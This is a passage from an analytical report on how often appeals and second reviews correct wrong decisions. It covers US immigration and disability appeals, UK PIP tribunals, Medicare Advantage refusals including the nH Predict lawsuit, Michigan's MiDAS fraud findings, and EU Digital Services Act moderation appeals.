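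Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, describes what followed. The Board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and over half were summary orders with no explanation. The share of losers who went on to the federal courts rose sharply. Newman (2017), in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, gives the number of agency appeals filed each year in the two circuits that received most of them:

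| Circuit | 2001 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 237 | 1,066 | 2,784 |
| Ninth (California and other western states) | 1,054 | 3,899 | 6,870 |

The Board may have become closer to a rubber stamp, but a before-and-after comparison with no control group does not prove it. The number of members, the duty to give reasons and the pressure to work fast all changed at once. The appeals in the backlog may also have been weaker than earlier ones, in which case more affirmances would have been correct. When a decision gives no reasons, an outsider can't tell whether the member studied the file and agreed with the judge or barely looked at it.

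Faster review did not settle the disputes, and much of the work moved to the federal courts. *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR*, by CGRS, a refugee-law centre in San Francisco, makes a related objection to a more recent interim rule on the procedures of the Board of Immigration Appeals (BIA). It argues that the agency should have considered improving immigration judges' decisions, to make the volume of appeals more manageable, and hiring more support staff for the Board.

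### What the surge did to other people's appeals

Huang used this surge of cases as a natural experiment. It raised the total caseload of the Second and Ninth Circuits by more than 40% but barely affected the other circuits, which could serve as a comparison group. Huang measured outcomes in civil appeals from the district courts, on matters such as copyright and civil rights, rather than in the immigration cases, whose quality had clearly changed. He excluded criminal and prisoner cases because changes in federal law had disrupted both. Immigration appeals bypass the district courts, so the surge could not have altered the civil cases by adding to the trial judges' workload.

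As the surge grew, the two affected courts reversed a smaller share of civil decisions (counting remands and partial reversals), while the rate in other courts stayed roughly flat. The pattern held when Huang left out cases where a party had no lawyer, and again when he left out cases involving the federal government. There was no sudden change in the number of civil appeals filed that might suggest a different mix of cases.

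In an earlier crisis, between 1996 and 1998, vacancies on the Second Circuit grew until five of its 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell, then rebounded once the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics is unlikely to explain both the fall and the rise, since the departures and the new appointments both moved the court towards judges chosen by Democratic presidents. A change in legal doctrine is also an unlikely cause, because it would have had to reverse itself within about two years.

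In 2016, the legal scholar Shay Lavie studied the same surge and concluded that the quality of the Second Circuit's decisions had fallen. Newman replied to Lavie in a 2017 article, but several of his objections also apply to Huang. Lavie estimated a fall of only 1.3 percentage points, or 13 outcomes in every 1,000 civil appeals, and Newman thinks the most likely cause is a slight change in the mix of cases. He also found that the judges' workload grew less than filings did. Total filings in the Second Circuit rose 66% between 2001 and 2005, but a hand count of court calendars from before and during the surge showed that the number of cases reaching a panel of judges rose only 16%.

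Lavie assumes that busy judges affirm because a reversal takes longer to write. Newman replies that a reversal may need to address only one winning argument, while an affirmance must answer all the main ones. He cites a reversal of four pages and an affirmance of 29. His examples show that reversals can be quick to write, but not that they usually are. Newman also points out that Lavie does not name any affirmance that should have been a reversal.

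A change in the mix of cases could easily explain a 1.3-point fall in one court. It less convincingly explains a decline in both courts flooded with cases and an earlier fall and recovery in one of them. The evidence from the Ninth Circuit is less settled. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* notes that Lavie and Huang read the same data differently. Huang saw fewer reversals in both courts, while Lavie thought the Ninth Circuit had coped by changing its procedures, with slightly fewer dissents and slightly more published opinions.

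The workload effect seems real but small, so it can explain only a little of the high affirmance rate. It is still troubling, because a person's chance of winning an appeal should not depend on how many unrelated cases are waiting. It could also be hard to spot, because judges can cite the same standard of review while applying it more leniently. Some of the change may have been open, though, since Huang notes that the Second Circuit had long reviewed mixed questions of law and fact afresh, but that some of its later civil decisions allowed the clear-error standard for certain questions. Huang does not claim that the lighter review was worse. It may have lowered the correction rate by letting more errors stand, but it may also have lowered the damage rate by keeping judges from replacing reasonable rulings with their own preferences.

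### What courts add beyond the single case

A published appeal decision sets a precedent that later courts in the circuit must follow, so a reversal can correct a rule that many trial judges were applying. A mistaken ruling can spread an error just as widely. The Supreme Court seldom reviews appeals courts' decisions, and *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these courts as frequently the final arbiters of legal questions in their areas.

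Most appeals do not produce a precedent, because unpublished decisions generally do not bind later panels, and the courts left 85.9% of their decisions unpublished in the year to September 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Type of Opinion or Order Filed in Cases Terminated on the Merits*. The courts still gave reasons in about 95% of cases, and issued 1,169 decisions without comment. Written reasons let the loser see why the appeal failed and give a higher court something to check. In Newman's study, his court changed the judgment in 46% of its published opinions and 3% of its unpublished orders. Judges have more to explain when they reverse, so this gap doesn't show that publication made them more willing to reverse.

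Three judges normally hear each appeal. If each were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right 89.6% of the time. Real panels gain less because the judges read the same briefs and discuss the case together. Panels heard oral argument in only 23.8% of cases, according to the office's *Cases Terminated on the Merits After Oral Arguments or Submission on Briefs*. A larger group of the court's judges, sitting *en banc*, decided only 42 cases.

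### Are the reversals right?

There is little direct evidence that reversals are more often right than the rulings they replace. Newman or his clerks read every reversal in his study, and he judged that the overwhelming majority involved reasonably debatable points of law. He was satisfied with the work of both levels of court, but admitted that he was not impartial, having taken part in nearly a quarter of the reversals.

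If a point of law is debatable, it may make little sense to ask which court was right. The appeal court's answer becomes the law for that circuit, and its main benefit is that everyone there follows the same rule. As with the veterans' appeals, it is also hard to tell whether a remand corrected an error. In 59 of Newman's cases, the Second Circuit sent the matter back for further findings without deciding that the wrong side had won.

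Eisenberg and Farber define the right outcome as one that an appeal court would not reverse or remand. That assumption works for a model of who appeals, but it can't be used to test the appeal courts because it makes them right by definition. A test would need evidence from outside the court system, such as DNA that later clears a convicted person. For questions without such proof, other judges could do blind reviews of a random sample of affirmed and reversed cases.

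## What happens when refused benefits and insurance claims are reviewed again?

Appeal judges work mainly from the trial record, but people refused disability benefits in the United States and the United Kingdom can have their claims decided afresh with new evidence. The body that refused the claim first reconsiders it, usually on paper, and the claimant can then ask for a hearing before a judge or tribunal. In both countries, hearings overturn a far larger share of refusals than reconsideration does.

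In the US, the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the main disability programmes. Claimants who are refused can ask for reconsideration, in which a new examiner reviews the file, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for SSA but decides independently. The Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group in New York, reports that claimants succeed in 16% of reconsiderations and 50% of hearings. It also cites a claimants' representatives' group as saying that reconsideration adds about eight months. The hearing stage takes another 265 days on average, SSA told the Washington Examiner (*Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, 2026).

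The UK's main disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), helps with the extra costs of a long-term condition. Claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can go to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025 through each stage:

| | First decisions on a claim | Reviews of an existing award |
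|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions that led to a reconsideration request | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions overturned, out of those heard | 65% | 80% |

Tribunals overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they heard in April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). DWP changed the award in 26% of the reconsiderations it completed in the quarter to April. The 26% is higher than the 16% in the table partly because it includes other kinds of decision, such as reviews of existing awards and refusals for returning a form late.

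### Why hearings overturn more

A hearing lets the claimant explain how a condition affects daily life and answer questions about gaps in the file. It can also include medical records that the first examiner never saw. In the US, the judge considers the claimant's condition up to the date of the new decision. Someone whose health has worsened during the wait, or who has reached an age at which claimants are expected to retrain less, can therefore win even if the original refusal was right.

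UK tribunals cannot take later deterioration into account. In *KG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the judge directed that any further evidence must concern the claimant's circumstances at the date of the original decision. A new medical report can still help if it describes the claimant's condition on that date.

DWP has also recorded why tribunals disagreed with it. Davies (2024), in *Personal Independence Payment*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives the main reason for each overturned decision:

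| Main recorded reason | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Oral evidence | 67% | 43% | 37% |
| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 13% | 41% | 56% |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 6% |

In 2016, another minister said that new evidence was the leading reason in 75% of recorded overturns (Tomlinson, 2016, *Personal Independence Payment*). By 2023, the usual reason was instead that the tribunal interpreted largely the same facts differently, so the reconsideration could often have reached the tribunal's result. These categories overlap, since questioning a claimant may change how a panel interprets facts it already had, but the system stores only one reason per appeal.

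New evidence can also lead paper reviews to change more decisions. In 2019, DWP staff began contacting claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The timing suggests that some earlier reconsiderations failed because staff lacked information they could have got by phone, but there was no comparison group, and the share has since fallen.

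Selection explains some of the gap between the stages, since only about a third of reconsiderations lead to an appeal and the people who persist may have stronger cases. It can't explain all of it. The first decisions in the table led to about 710,000 reconsiderations, which changed roughly 114,000 awards. DWP then conceded about 48,000 appeals, and tribunals overturned another 108,000 decisions. Suppose that everyone who gave up had a hopeless case, which is the assumption most favourable to the reconsiderations. They still caught only 114,000 of the 270,000 decisions that eventually changed. If those changes were all right, the correction rate was at most about 42%. (The inputs are rounded, and some of the errors only came to light through later evidence.)

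The same assumption implies that about 26% of the decisions upheld at reconsideration were wrong. If the people who gave up had cases as strong as those of the people who continued, the share would be closer to 65%.

### Removing a stage

From October 1999 to March 2020, SSA tested a process in ten US states that skipped reconsideration, so claimants went straight from a first refusal to a hearing. SSA later restored the step, and the whole country again has the same process. It notes that the test affected the proportion of claims awarded at each level, which makes it harder to compare states or track changes over time.

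Removing reconsideration could raise the success rate at hearings without judges becoming more generous. If 1,000 refused claimants all keep challenging the decision until they win or a judge rules, then at current rates reconsideration allows 160 of the claims and judges allow half of the other 840, so 580 claimants win. Without reconsideration, all 1,000 go to a judge. If judges would also have allowed the first 160, the same 580 people win, but the success rate at hearings rises from 50% to 58%.

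The stages also affect who persists. If a quarter of the 840 give up after their second refusal, and their cases are as strong as the others', only 475 people win under the two-stage system. The extra review would then discourage 105 people who could have won an award. But it also gives 160 people a decision without waiting for a judge and keeps their cases out of the hearing queue. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the RECON Act, would make reconsideration optional.

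### Medicare Advantage refusals

Private Medicare Advantage insurers review their own refusals first. In 2024 they wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least in part, which comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals. The random sample from 2019 described earlier, in which 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, also suggests that the error rate among all refusals was far below 81%. But the figures are from different years, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because a doctor sent a missing document, not because the first reviewer misjudged the file.

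KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports newer figures, from 2025, for non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Because the 2025 figures cover a different set of insurers and requests from the 2024 figures, the lower Medicare figure does not necessarily mean that the rate fell.

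The difference between the three markets may come from automatic outside review, which only Medicare Advantage has. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its refusal must send the file to an outside reviewer, as CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains. HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely at their own decisions. That prospect could also lead them to reverse refusals that were right, because losing before the outside reviewer lowers a plan's published quality rating.

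Figures for care after a hospital stay make it harder to treat reversals as a plain count of mistakes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together HHS OIG's findings on 19 insurers in June 2024:

| Type of care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
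| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its nursing-facility refusals that were appealed, according to the trade publication Becker's in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either nearly all of those refusals were wrong, or the company gives way to almost anyone who appeals. In the second case, the review would be as uninformative as a rubber stamp about whether a refusal was right. The company may give way partly because nursing-facility stays cost less than some other care. Medicare's average payment in 2023 was $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital.

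Either explanation is bad for the 82% of patients who did not appeal. If the appealed refusals were wrong, many of the others probably were too. If insurers concede whenever they are challenged, patients with equally good claims get different care depending on whether anyone appeals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* raises concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed and recommends that CMS fix whatever is going wrong in the initial reviews.

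### The nH Predict lawsuit

The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of the nursing-facility requests that HHS OIG examined. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers made the decision themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, the insurers overturned 97%. NaviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much care a patient will need, but the overturn rate does not show whether or how the tool influenced any refusal.

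A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the nH Predict tool to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, but this figure is based on reversals on appeal, and appealed denials are not a random sample of the tool's output.

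InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is true, clinicians had little freedom to disagree with the projection, and their review would have been close to a rubber stamp. The company denies that the tool decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the tool is a guide for informing families and care providers, and that Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan determine coverage.

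The court has not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 it let some of the claims proceed. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, wholly or partly granting six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, as Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Records of how often clinicians departed from the forecast, and whether the clinicians or the forecast proved right, would be better evidence about the tool than the appeal figures.

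### Michigan's bulk review

Michigan later reviewed its automated decisions in bulk, including those that nobody had appealed. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that checked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could make a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits.

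The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after federal officials raised concerns and claimants sued. It then re-examined the earlier ones and concluded that 93% of a first batch of 22,427 were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, and it judged that 85% of the 40,195 fully automatic ones were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

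These rates largely avoid the selection effect, but they cover only findings of fraud, so they do not show how much fraud the system missed. A withdrawn finding did not always mean the claimant was entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. The 44% suggests that involving a person did not make the findings reliable, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases than the computer did.

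When first verdicts are wrong this often, a second review needs very little skill to help. If 15% of findings are right, a review breaks even when its correction rate is only about 0.18 times its damage rate. Withdrawing every automatic finding without reading it would have been right 85% of the time.

### The right to a human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article does not specify how to conduct the review. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence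 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person signs off on it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber had not shown that humans played more than a symbolic role in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more room to automate decisions needed for a contract.

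The EU's platform work directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, is more specific about the reviewer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The staff who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish staff for doing so. A target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth would be hard to reconcile with that protection.

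Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024. It would have let people appeal an unfavourable decision about matters such as jobs, loans or insurance, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027. It lets people correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful review by someone with authority to change the outcome, but businesses have to provide that review only to the extent commercially reasonable.

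## Do appeals against content moderation catch wrong decisions?

Social media companies and online marketplaces let users contest decisions to remove posts, block listings or suspend accounts. In the EU, where companies must publish the results, they reversed almost 50 million of these decisions in two years. If most of the reversals were right, they corrected a great many errors. But few users appeal, hardly any take their case outside the company, and the company that made the decision usually reviews it.

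### The path of an appeal

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the steps for users in the EU. Suppose TikTok removes someone's video.

1. **First decision.** Software, a person or both conclude that the video breaks a rule. The rule is nearly always the platform's own. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).
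2. **Statement of reasons.** TikTok must tell the user which rule or law it applied and whether it used automation. It also sends a record to a public database.
3. **Internal complaint.** Under Article 20, the user can ask TikTok to look again, free of charge. TikTok may not decide the complaint solely by automated means.
4. **Outside dispute body.** Under Article 21, the user can choose any certified body that handles that kind of dispute. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform bears the fees if the user wins. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.
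5. **Court.** The user can still go to a national court.

Someone who reports a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies, which differ in the platforms, topics and languages they cover.

The statement of reasons should show whether software made the decision, but the labels are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight large social platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own summary reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all of its statements as involving no automation,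 which the researchers consider implausible because X had acted on the day the content appeared.

The DSA bans purely automated complaint decisions and requires qualified staff to supervise the process, but it does not require a reviewer who is new to the case or say how closely the reviewer must look. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that 90% of company auditors' opinions on compliance with this rule in 2025 were positive. The share of negative opinions on how promptly platforms told people the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%. These audits test whether platforms follow the required procedure, not whether their complaint decisions are right.

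In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was not letting users challenge decisions effectively. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission was concerned that users could not properly explain why they disagreed or supply supporting evidence. A reviewer in such a system sees little more than the first decision-maker did. Meta denies breaking the law and points to changes it has made to its appeals process.

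### How often platforms reverse themselves

The overall reversal rate of 30% in the Commission's two-year figures hides large differences between services. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation on a personal website, draws on the reports that platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Among the services that disclosed outcomes, it puts the reversal rate at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Some of the individual rates are:

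| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

The YouTube figure looks odd compared with the company's numbers for the previous six months. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of those reversals restored a creator's ability to earn money from a video, not deleted material.

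Part of the gap may come from advertising, which Google reported separately in the first half of the year and the compilation may have included. With advertising included, YouTube reversed about 867,000 decisions in the first half, or 40% of those it upheld or reversed. The 9.6% for the second half is about 673,000 reversals. Reversals therefore fell by roughly a fifth, while complaints rose from 2.2 million to 7 million, so most of the drop in the rate came from millions of extra complaints that failed. YouTube may have begun to count a different kind of complaint, or many more people with weak cases may have complained. In either case, the lower rate would not mean that its reviewers had become five times stricter.

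The high rate at Google Shopping is easier to believe, because Google's own figures put it at 73% for the first half of 2025. Sellers contested fewer than 0.07% of the service's automated decisions. Google overturned 71% of the contested decisions it had finished reviewing, which is less than 0.05% of all the automated decisions. Google also suspended users 40,355 times for repeatedly filing complaints it considered baseless. It closes such users' complaints without assessing them, which keeps some weak appeals out of the count.

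Marketplaces probably also differ from social networks in what they review. A seller can often settle a dispute with a document, such as proof that a product is genuine, while documents are less help in deciding whether a joke is harassment. Google notes that it may reverse a decision when the person appealing provides new information. A marketplace also earns money from the listings it restores, which may make it more lenient. These explanations fit the high reversal rates at SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon, but the published figures do not show how many reversals came from new evidence, commercial leniency or mistakes in the original decision.

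People who complain that a platform refused to remove content also seem to fare worse than people who complain about action it took. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question (Arimont, 2026), cites tests by HateAid, an organisation that campaigns against online abuse. HateAid reported illegal content and complained when platforms refused to act. Its success rate on those complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Nearly 99% of the complaints YouTube received in early 2025, excluding advertising, were about action it had taken, and the rest were about its refusal to remove something. With that mix of complaints, a fall like HateAid's would barely change the overall reversal rate.

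### How many errors remain?

Google measured the accuracy of automated moderation on Google Maps without relying on appeals. People checked a random sample of users' contributions, such as reviews and photos, and agreed with the software on 88% of them (margin of error 81% to 92%), so the software was wrong roughly one time in eight. But Google reversed 61% of the contested Maps decisions that it either upheld or reversed in the same six months. Accuracy in the sample ranged from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Norwegian, a difference that appeal figures might not show.

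TikTok's reversals can be roughly compared with the errors the company says it makes. Trujillo and colleagues found that its reports for the second half of 2025 list 258.7 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative in the EU and give its automated moderation a precision of 97.6%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really were violations, so about 2.4% of automated removals would have been wrong. At the compiled reversal rate of 46.2%, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or 2.8% of its actions.

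The reversals slightly exceed the total number of errors, although they should be fewer because not everyone with a wrongly removed video appeals. TikTok may have reversed some correct decisions, or its precision figure may be too high. The two counts may also cover different things, because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up or decisions from an earlier period. The comparison is also uncertain because the database contains only 169.2 million of the 258.7 million actions.

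Complaints numbered about 6% of actions, so most of TikTok's decisions probably went unchallenged. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. The reinstatement figure probably leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

### Outside review: Appeals Centre Europe

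An outside body that reviews a platform's decision doesn't have to defend it as its own. Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator certified in 2024, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights.

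In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, so the Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

The Centre could examine the content in less than a third of the disputes it decided. If the platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

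| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Upheld after examining the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned after examining the content | 1,714 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it examined. Including default decisions, users won 88% of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to how often platforms were wrong, because 7,378 of the 9,092 user wins were defaults, decided without examining the content.

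The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Meta seems to withhold content whatever the merits of the ban, so default decisions in these disputes are probably poor evidence of whether the bans were wrong. Platforms sometimes tell the Centre that they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. In some cases they argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes.

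YouTube gave a different reason for withholding content in the Centre's first year. A spokesperson said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content.

The 59% needs care too, because it combines very different kinds of dispute:

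| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after examining the content | Overturned after examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

About three-quarters of the examined disputes concerned content that a platform had left up, which the Centre can often view by opening the link itself. Of these, 1,433 involved alleged hate speech, almost half of all examined disputes, and the Centre overturned 70% of the platforms' decisions in them. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the examined disputes and won 68%. They know the rules and choose which posts to report, so their success rate is little evidence about the typical post that a platform leaves up. The Centre overturned only 31%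 of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation.

Suspensions are the largest group of disputes and the one the Centre least often gets to examine. Of those it examined, it overturned 25 of 56 on Facebook, 6 of 20 on Instagram and 14 of 56 on TikTok. If the Centre had examined every case and overturned each type of dispute at the same rate as among those it did examine, its overall rate would have been about 47%, well below both 59% and 88%. This figure is a guess, because the few suspensions for which platforms sent the content may have been unusually easy to justify.

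### User Rights and what happens after a ruling

User Rights, a Berlin-based body that Germany certified in 2024, found platforms' original decisions unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have an interest in the system's success.

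As at Appeals Centre Europe, missing content inflates the rate of decisions against platforms. When User Rights needed a platform to supply restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without full information, nearly all in the complainant's favor. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. That rate is still high, but it comes from a selected group of cases. User Rights rejected as inadmissible 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and the people who reach it have chosen to persist with their complaints.

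User Rights also passes the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before any ruling. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. The explanations may have revealed mistakes that the platforms had missed. Platforms may also have conceded because arguing over one post was not worth the trouble.

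A ruling corrects an error only if the platform acts on it. User Rights calculates how often platforms end up handling content as it recommends, and the rate was near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These rates also count cases that the platform conceded early and cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so they don't directly measure how often platforms obey rulings against them. A platform that conceded 40 of 100 cases, won 30 and ignored the 30 rulings against it would still have a rate of 70%.

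A second measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Even allowing for complaints that deserved to fail, a complainant's chance of a remedy depended heavily on the platform.

Other evidence on compliance is incomplete but mostly discouraging. Google reported implementing none of the 65 rulings that outside bodies made against it in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe does not get consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. A minority of the rest upheld the platform and so required no action.

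Users of the very large platforms submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. That is about one for every 1,800 internal complaints that failed. The bodies decided 7,770 of the disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of those. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of the year, the Commission reported that share as 52% of closed cases. Default decisions may explain much of the difference, since Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes about suspensions in June 2025.

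Many people do not know that these bodies exist. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, recalls that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024. It received 128 on the day it published its second report in May 2026, its highest daily number from individuals. Hughes takes this as evidence that people use the system once they hear of it (*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, 2026). But more disputes would not help most suspended users unless platforms also sent the bodies the content.

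### AI reviewing AI

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. Constantin reports that it later laid off thousands of staff, including some who had done that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools catch 10% more violations than human staff and make fewer mistakes. Its spokesman said that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new system. But Meta's accuracy figures cover only first decisions, so they do not measure how often its AI reviews correct wrong decisions or reverse right ones. A review by the same model or a similar one could repeat the original error.

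The outcome of an appeal can depend more on what information the reviewer has than on whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. A reviewer who looked only at what the accounts had posted might well have upheld the ban every time, because the mistake was about who had posted it. An AI reviewer with access to login records might have spotted the takeover, which a human without those records could have missed. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but got her accounts back only after a newspaper intervened. A European in her position could not have appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, because it does not accept disputes about hacked accounts.

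Meta used an automated process to refuse Camille Hanson's appeal. She runs her business from Portugal, so the DSA should protect her. If nobody at Meta took part in the refusal, it appears to have broken the rule against purely automated complaint decisions. Meta also told her that she could not request another review, which seems to conflict with her right to go to an outside body. Going to one would probably have ended in a default decision, because Meta rarely supplies the content behind a suspension.

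AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also ban users, who can appeal to the company through an online form. Banned users may have even less access to outside review than people on social media, because Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA apply to online platforms, which make users' content public, and a private conversation with a chatbot may not qualify. The company holds most of the evidence but may lack context the user has, such as a security researcher's permission to test the system they asked about. The share of bans reversed would reveal little about accuracy, because many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open new ones instead of appealing. A better test would be to have people check a random sample of bans using both the conversation and the user's explanation.

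## What has the Oversight Board's review changed?

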